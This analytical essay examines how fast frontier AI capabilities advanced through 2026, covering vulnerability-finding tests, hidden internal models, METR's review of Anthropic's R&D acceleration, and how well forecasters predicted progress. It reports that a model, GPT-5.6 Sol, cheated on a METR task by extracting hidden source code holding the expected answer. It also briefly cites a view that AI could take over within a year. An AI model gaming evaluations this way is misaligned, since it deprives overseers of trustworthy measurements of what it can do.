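Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* replied that AISLE had already done the hard part. They compared the test to handing someone a needle and a straw, when the real task is to search a haystack. A model that searches a large program must also recognise sound code, and most of the models AISLE tested did this badly. After a reader raised the problem, AISLE showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and they reported a flaw that was no longer there in 12 of the 18 runs.

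If a program has 10,000 functions and five contain a serious flaw, a model that catches all five but also wrongly flags two-thirds of the others would raise more than 6,600 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code may be lower, since the repaired function still looked much like the flawed one and AISLE's prompts may have encouraged the models to find something. But even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms alongside the five real flaws.

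Fort concedes much of this. The tests gave the models the right code and sometimes hints, so the results are an upper limit on what the models could find alone. None of the models proposed splitting the FreeBSD attack across 15 separate requests, as Mythos Preview did, though several proposed other approaches that AISLE did not test. Fort answers that a good scaffold can choose where to look and filter out false alarms. In a discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort added that critics were confusing the small-model tests with AISLE's working system, whose record matches and sometimes beats that of Mythos Preview.

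AISLE has an interest in the claim because it sells this kind of system, but the confirmed flaws it found are still good evidence that people could find serious bugs with available models well before April 2026. They do not show that small models could do this alone, since AISLE's experts designed the system and chose larger models where those worked better. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second attempt to reproduce Anthropic's results, and both reports left open whether Mythos Preview was better at building working attacks. AISI's network tests suggest that it was, because Opus 4.6 never completed an attack that Mythos Preview completed three times in ten. Earlier models could therefore already recognise these flaws, but completing a long attack was probably a new ability.

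### Smaller breaks between models, and less warning

A jump in official scores can overstate progress when earlier models had abilities that those scores missed. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, far above the official scores of earlier models. Fox and colleagues had already reported 97.4% with Claude Fable 5, a June release, when they counted the better of two runs on each game. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.2%. Both results used the public games and let the model run code, while Astra got its score without running code. Astra also scored twice as high as Opus 5 in the plain scaffold, so the newer model was better. But the improvement in what people could do with the best available model was much smaller than the difference in official scores.

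A forecaster who retests old models in new scaffolds would therefore see fewer and smaller breaks between models. Retesting helps explain past progress, but it offers little reassurance to anyone preparing for misuse. A release gives companies and governments a date on which to test a model, restrict access or warn those at risk, whereas anyone can produce a better scaffold at any time for a model that many people already use. Fox and colleagues published their code, and Strands Agents built the same approach into its software for developers. When a scaffold is public, the warning time between the first usable sign of an ability and its wide availability can shrink to the time it takes to download a program.

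Restricting the newest models offers only partial protection. In June 2026 the US government was limiting access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that other AI security tools already rivalled these models at finding and exploiting serious flaws. This helps defenders who lack access to the restricted models, but attackers can build such tools too.

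A company that hosts its own model can watch how people use it and tighten its safeguards when a new method appears, but it has no such control over an open-weight model. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* reports that a researcher has already used the open-weight Kimi K3 to find new flaws, and anyone who runs such a model privately can do the same without the developer's knowledge.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers apply protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. If developers expect a later technique to bring a fivefold gain and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the buffer has to cover about 8 months of progress. For two such techniques whose gains multiply, it has to cover almost 17 months. The lead on Epoch's index changes about every seven weeks, so even the shorter buffer would mean restricting roughly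 five successive leading models before one was known to be dangerous. Companies are unlikely to accept such restrictions for every ability, which makes it more important to keep testing models after release. ARC Prize now plans to publish scores from both its plain scaffold and one that uses the developer's own memory features, and METR expects to repeat its comparison with commercial agents as new models appear.

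## Evidence from inside AI companies

Outsiders can retest released models to find out what they could already do, but they can't retest a model that a company hasn't released. AI companies use their strongest models for their own research first, and some of those models never go on sale. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of its internal data, and OpenAI and Google published figures on how well AI does their staff's work.

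### Models the public cannot see

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased system called Model 2. According to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic considered it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and planned to use it only internally. Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic calculates this index partly from its own benchmarks, so its scores are not on the same scale as Epoch's.

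OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company's staff were running experiments with Astra-class models in July 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it moved the model to more secure research environments. It mentioned this evidence publicly in September, the month GPT-6 Astra went on sale. AISI's results on Zero Energy came out in December.

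Public measurements misrepresent the pace of AI progress when the delay between internal use and release changes. A constant delay only makes them out of date. Suppose a company's best internal model gains two index points a month, and the delay grows from one month to four over half a year. The best public model gains only six points, while the best internal model gains twelve. If the company then releases its newest model immediately, the public record jumps by eight points in a day. Outsiders would see a slowdown followed by a leap, even though progress inside the company was steady.

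### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on a METR team's work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team put in roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

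METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main published evidence is the AECI. METR estimated that its scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure: Anthropic's earlier numbers may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The choice of analysis matters a great deal for planning, because 1.1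 would mean that the pace had barely changed, while 2.9 would mean that progress expected to take three years would take about one.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would then account for 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It also found no bottleneck holding back progress, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

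Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, adds that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up are also missing. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

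METR took no payment except free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. Its judgment therefore deserves more weight than a company's own claim, but the published index alone would support only a weaker conclusion.

The outside review exposed one gap between what Anthropic knew and what it had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

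The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic made a doubling one of its safety thresholds. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public gets little warning from a threshold if it hears only that a company has not reached it. Publishing the estimate itself every few months would have shown how close Anthropic was.

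An assessment like METR's is also slow, and this one took eleven weeks. At the new pace of about 29 points a year, Anthropic's index would have risen six points in that time, roughly the size of the jump people have since been arguing about.

### Whether Mythos was a jump

Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored about eight points higher on Anthropic's index than Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. The index had been rising by about 15 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about 5.5 points above the trend, or a little over four months ahead of it. Anthropic said at the time that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. Opus 4.7, which followed within days, was back on the earlier trend.

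In Anthropic's trend fits, the estimated acceleration depends heavily on where the break is placed. With a break at Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9-fold. With a break at Opus 4.6, less than three months later, it rises more than fourfold, because the second line rises to Mythos Preview's score in only two months.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with no change in pace before or after. But Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, because their capabilities continued to rise faster than the earlier trend. Adding the most recent of these models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

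The forum writer dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it fits well if scores jump with Mythos and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump alone doesn't fit, dprkay agrees, but Mythos Preview was so far ahead of Opus 4.7 that dprkay finds it hard to assume there was no jump. The table compares the three accounts, using an old pace of 15 points a year, a jump of 5.5 points in April, and the speed-ups that METR and dprkay estimated.

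| Account | Points gained, October 2025 to October 2026 | Points gained in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in April, old pace afterwards | 20.5 | 15 |
| Jump in April, pace 1.63 times as fast afterwards | 25 | 24.5 |
| No jump, pace 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 | 28.5 | 28.5 |

The last two accounts differ by only three or four points after a year, which is hard to detect with error bars this wide. A planner would also prepare in nearly the same way for either, so has much less to lose by confusing them than by wrongly assuming that the old pace has returned. The results from the internal models contradict that assumption.

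Capabilities may have jumped even if METR is right about training compute. Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, and a company that starts training larger models may get a one-time gain even if its total compute grows no faster. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were below it. The later Opus models then improved faster than the Mythos models, perhaps because Anthropic could train them on Mythos's output. That catch-up has to end when they match Mythos, so a trend line through the Opus models alone would overstate the long-term pace of improvement.

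A rival explanation does not involve help from AI. Reasoning models brought what Epoch AI measured as a jump and a faster trend in the public index in 2024, but nostalgebraist points out in a recent comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this break was in OpenAI's results. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024. Their break came in late 2025 and was also roughly a doubling. Each company sped up once, rather than the frontier as a whole speeding up twice. Perhaps Anthropic got the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

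The catch-up explanation fits several of METR's own findings, including the smaller acceleration across all developers and the role of other factors in late 2025. One of the Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted also favoured a non-AI explanation, though Anthropic redacted what it was. METR's judgment that AI is the main reason the fast pace has continued counts against catch-up, but it rests on evidence nobody else can see. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should stay near the new level or fall back as the method's easy gains run out, whereas if AI is driving the pace, stronger models should push it higher still. Another year of internal scores, if Anthropic publishes them, would help distinguish the explanations.

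### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute, c, and software efficiency, s. If the total doubles while c stays the same, the growth rate of software efficiency must rise from s to 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times its old rate. Cotra puts this multiple at about 2.5 to 3 and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up. The industry-wide figures from Bengio and colleagues, fivefold annual growth in compute and two- to sixfold in efficiency, would give a multiple of 2.9 to 4.3.

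Software progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and chips to run experiments on. Cotra assumes the two are equally important, so that the rate of software progress is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute).

With the chips held fixed, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.

Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so the same speed-up produces less progress over time. Keeping up the doubled pace for several months requires a growing boost to labour. Cotra therefore guesses that the boost is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold boost, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to that guess.

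That agreement is weaker support than it looks. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's own research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In one METR experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they were using early-2025 tools and had little experience with them.

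Code output suggests a smaller boost. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding was half of a researcher's work and nothing else got faster, the same square-root formula turns an eightfold increase into a 2.8-fold boost to labour. Software progress would then be 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. The true boost could be larger, because AI presumably helps with other work too, or smaller, because AI-written code is often longer than it needs to be.

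The assumption about experiments matters even more. In April, when staff reported a fourfold boost, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a boost of about 40-fold. By that estimate, a 12-fold boost would speed up progress by only about 60%. Cotra's formula and Anthropic's give such different results because nobody has measured how much research slows down when there are more ideas to test but no more chips. The tenfold figure is best read as what METR's estimate would require under Cotra's assumptions, not as separate evidence that the estimate is right.

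### Success rates on real research tasks

In its September report, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation as of mid-August. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate, from records of agents' work, how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates rose at several task lengths from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

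OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The median researcher's daily use had reached $2,400. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) highlights how uneven the results were. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing complex inference code, the software that serves a model to its users.

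These rates are hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up, at least at OpenAI. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of a task's normal time giving instructions and checking the result, then does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At a 46% success rate, the average task takes 64% of the old time, so the researcher works 1.6 times as fast. At 79%, the researcher works 3.2 times as fast. If a tenth of the job doesn't speed up, the overall speed-up can't exceed tenfold, however much the rest improves. This estimate is too pessimistic in some respects, since failed attempts often produce useful work and agents also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have run.

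Naam uses the same data and similar figures that Google published for Gemini 4 Argon to argue that the well-known charts are badly misleading about real work. Naam estimated the 80% time horizon of each company's model from its ECI score, using the past relationship between ECI scores and METR's horizons. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A separate estimate for the best model available on 1 September was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

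The lower ratios are fairer because they compare similar measures. The latest models METR tested could finish week-long tasks about half the time. With the illustrative slope of 0.6 used earlier for METR's curve, that implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours. This is much closer to Naam's estimates for the companies' own models than to 26.7. Even so, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would put real research work a year and a half behind the benchmark at one doubling every 3.6 months.

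Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. This is mildly good news for adaptation, since it suggests that models reach a given score on METR's chart well before they show the same ability in ordinary work. The delay is useful only if it stays roughly constant, though, and Naam says it is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

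The success rates on longer tasks suggest faster growth than the 80% horizon does. Going from 23% to 46% in seven months raises the log-odds of success by about 1.05. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.6, the horizon doubled every four months. Combining the 46% with the 12-minute horizon gives a flatter slope of 0.4 and a doubling every 2.7 months. Either way, the pace is close to METR's. Both findings can be true if agents got much better at long tasks but only a little more reliable at short ones, which flattens the curve and slows the growth of the 80% horizon. The period measured also matters, because much of the gain since March may have come before June.

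Success rates are also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. They probably assign harder work as agents improve, so a flat success rate could conceal rapid progress. If researchers have also learned to give agents the tasks they do well, a rising rate could exaggerate progress.

Naam answers three objections that readers raised:

- The ECI may be a poor way to estimate time horizons. This has some force, because METR's task suite could not measure horizons above 16 hours reliably for most of 2026, so estimates for the newest models extend a relationship beyond the data behind it.
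- Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. It would need a lead of about 18 months to close a 33-fold gap, and in November OpenAI's best public model roughly tied Anthropic's on Epoch's index. Naam's reply to Anthropic is that it should publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.
- Some of the tasks may have been impossible. If one in ten is, an agent has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if more than one in five is, it can never get there. This could shrink the measured 80% horizon drastically, but would do much less to the 50% horizon.

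Together, the 46% and 12-minute figures imply that OpenAI's 50% horizon is a little over two hours. METR's figure of a working week is about 19 times as long, so the gap remains large even on the measure that impossible tasks affect least.

Among the internal evidence, monthly success rates come closest to an early warning. OpenAI published its October figures less than three weeks after the month ended, and a partial success rate gives some notice that a higher one may follow. If companies published these rates every month for each kind of task, readers could also tell whether a jump was general or limited to certain kinds of task.

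### Planning and judgment

Most of those tasks were parts of projects that people had planned. According to OpenAI, very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the priorities and decided which results to follow up.

If engineering and judgment are complements, research could speed up sharply even if models' judgment improves gradually. Faster engineering would bring smaller and smaller gains as long as people still had to choose the questions and judge the answers, so progress could look steady for some time. Once models' judgment became good enough, they could use all the existing engineering capacity without waiting for people, and research could accelerate. METR's time horizons and Anthropic's index mostly measure well-specified tasks, so they might show nothing unusual until the faster research had produced stronger models.

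## How well forecasters predicted progress

People outside AI companies learn of such an acceleration late, so they have to rely on forecasts. These can be wrong even when progress is smooth. If a forecaster extends a steady exponential with the wrong doubling time, the error grows every month. A forecaster can also foresee a jump if they know that a company will release a much larger model in spring. Judging how predictable progress was therefore requires comparing forecasts with what happened.

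### The seven-month trend against later results

When METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about one hour. The table projects growth from that model's release in February 2025 at two rates: the seven-month doubling time and a four-month one, the middle of the three-to-five-month range that METR had suggested for 2024. Horizons are in hours.

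| Model | Released | Seven-month trend | Four-month trend | Measured | Months ahead of seven-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.3 | 8 | about 12 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6.6 | 27 | about 40 | 18 |

The figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are METR's original ones. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes METR's correction of March 2026, and the last is the working week that Faisal relays. In August 2025 both trends were still plausible. After that the lead over the seven-month trend kept growing, which fits a change of slope rather than a single jump. GPT-5 had a longer horizon on METR's later tasks, which would put it about seven months ahead, but the lead still grows after GPT-5.

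Measurement error can't easily reconcile the seven-month trend with the result for Opus 4.6. The model's 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the 8 hours predicted by the four-month trend but not the 3.3 hours predicted by the seven-month trend. The seven-month trend would reach 5.8 hours if it started from the top of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval, 1 hour 46 minutes. But then METR must have badly underestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet and overestimated Opus 4.6 on largely the same tasks.

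Uncertainty about task lengths could also have inflated the latest figures. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting for it might lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. A 30% reduction would put Opus 4.6 at 8.4 hours, almost exactly on the four-month trend, while a 60% reduction would put it at 4.8 hours, still well above 3.3 hours.

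Forecasters in March 2025 therefore had a good estimate available, a doubling time shorter than the headline figure of seven months. It was based on six data points, while the seven-month figure was based on six years of data. Choosing the longer record was reasonable, but by September 2026 it gave a time horizon six times too short.

### Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published forecasts in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, including one for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went a little higher because recent progress might be faster than that trend.

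Seven weeks later, after METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the software forecasts "much too conservative". Cotra's new guess, published in Planned Obsolescence, was a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but agents had also completed some very well-specified projects, such as writing a web browser, that would take people weeks or months.

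Cotra also doubted that horizons would remain meaningful at such lengths. A team can split a month-long project into parts more easily than a one-hour debugging job. If agents can complete 80-hour tasks and keep good records, teams of them might handle much larger projects, and the measured horizon could increase sharply without a matching gain in skill.

By early December, the January forecast looked more accurate than its author had thought in March. GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is 1.7 times the forecast's median and close to its 80th percentile. The gap from the median is less than three months of progress at the November rate. With doubling times this short, a forecast can be wrong by a large factor and still be only a few months early or late. The March guess may prove a little high, since extending the 3.6-month doubling from Astra's release gives roughly 80 hours at the end of December.

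Someone must also be able to score such forecasts. In June, METR (2026) could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

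Cotra forecast that the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 by year's end. That looked accurate until Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. The five-point difference equals about four months of progress at the pace Cotra had assumed. Part of the error may come from changes in the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166, while Epoch's November newsletter gives it 169.

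The index forecast also came with a rule for individual tests, which was to expect the score the index implies. With the slope of about 0.3 estimated earlier for FrontierMath Tier 4, an index score of 169 corresponds to about 98%, the score OpenAI reported for Astra in September. Nobody could have made this exact calculation in January, because the slope is based partly on 2026 results. But the rule shows how a forecaster could expect one of the steepest rises on any benchmark without expecting a jump in general ability.

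Progress in research mathematics was harder to predict. Cotra was about 80% confident that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. That prediction looks wrong after OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May and its proofs in October. A good forecaster should expect to be wrong on one in five predictions made with 80% confidence.

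### Surveys of forecasters

A single forecaster may be lucky, so surveys with many participants are better evidence. AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked people to make forecasts about AI in 2025. According to its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI later compared their answers with the outcomes. The last column of the table shows how many of the participants' 80% intervals contained the outcome. About 80% of well-calibrated intervals would contain it.

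| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
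| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath combined two opposite errors. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result. Those who forecast after seeing the jump expected too much further progress, and their median was about 10% too high. Epoch's own reviewer had thought a score of 75% reasonable.

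Among the benchmarks, forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, where scores rose about twice as far as the median forecaster expected, measured in log-odds. Some forecasters did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest dangerous hacking ability. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, expecting scores to approach the maximum sooner than they did.

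The participants were not typical of the public or of experts. AI Digest recruited them mostly through X and its newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet even this group underestimated revenue by nearly half. The starting value was out of date, but tripling the correct value of $6.4 billion still gives only $19.2 billion, and tripling was at the high end of the growth many assumed. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. That did not require a sudden jump, because constant growth of 4.8 times a year would have produced the same total.

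The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of dangerous capabilities. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. The median for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was only 30%, but OpenAI raised that rating too. One such event is weak evidence against a 30% forecast, but participants were wrong to reason that models would not give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

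Forecasts in an older exercise were further off. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to what happened on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI gold medal at the Olympiad by July 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%.

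The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual total was 0.01 million. Their underestimates of AI progress therefore don't reflect a general habit of underrating new technology. Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

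In spring 2026, many experts still seem to have been extending the wrong trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents predicted the longest 80% horizon that would be reached by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

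The median expert predicted that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2028. The latest models reached it in 2026, according to a rough estimate based on METR's working-week figure.

A small prediction market did better with much the same public information. In March 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* put the chance of a doubling time under four months at 53% and the chance of one over seven months at 5%. METR's November figure was 3.6 months. The traders had to forecast the pace directly, which may have led them to focus on the recent data.

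Forecasters did well at predicting the next year's scores on tests that already had a trend, and at predicting how fast time horizons would grow when they used recent data. They did badly on revenue, AI help with dangerous biology, and famous mathematical problems. These outcomes are closer to what regulators and employers have to prepare for. They also have shorter records and depend on factors besides test scores, such as how many customers pay or how many problems a company tries.

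### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The arrival of very powerful AI is even harder to date, because the forecaster has to guess both the pace of progress and how much more is needed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published an unusually full record of its guesses. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a path to superhuman AI within three years. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

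AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows how two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, changed their median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported that month.

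| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In 2025, the forecast dates moved later, partly because events were running behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. Naam found a far larger shortfall, estimating that the scenario's 80% time horizons were more than 110 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data.

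Then the dates moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two main reasons. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4. Because of Opus 4.6, he had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers, from three years of work to one.

By a simple calculation, these two seemingly modest changes bring the date forward by nearly two years. Going from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes just over ten doublings, or 57 months at the old rate and 42 at the new one. Lowering the requirement from three working years to one removes another 1.6 doublings, or six months. In the group's more complicated full model, Kokotajlo's date for replacing the engineers moved by about a year and a half.

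In August the group reported little change, and Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

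METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced the group most. They calculated from it that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted, though benchmark scores had lagged behind the scenario's predictions. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The group took this as a sign that the model was wrong, but had not established why.

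Paul Christiano, who had long argued for smooth progress, has also revised his views. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. It also notes that many people remain sceptical, and most of the evidence behind METR's judgment is not public.

Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to the end of 2030 and most of the way back in nineteen months, while METR's horizons grew steadily. Suppose an agency needs two years to build a defence and wants it ready when AGI arrives. Going by Kokotajlo's January 2026 median, it could have waited until the end of 2028 to start. If AGI arrives at the start of 2028, which is about as likely as not according to the November forecasts, the agency should have started ten months before those forecasts came out.

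## Whether the pace left time to adapt

Starting to adapt late does less damage if new abilities take years to spread from the best AI models into ordinary use. Whether society had time to adapt therefore depends on how fast abilities spread, as well as on progress at the frontier. Writers on AI policy disagree about how slow that spread is and which dangers can arise only after it.

### Why large effects might take decades

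The best-known case that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish four stages: researchers invent better AI methods, companies build products with them, people and firms decide to adopt those products, and wider diffusion follows. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. They say the argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

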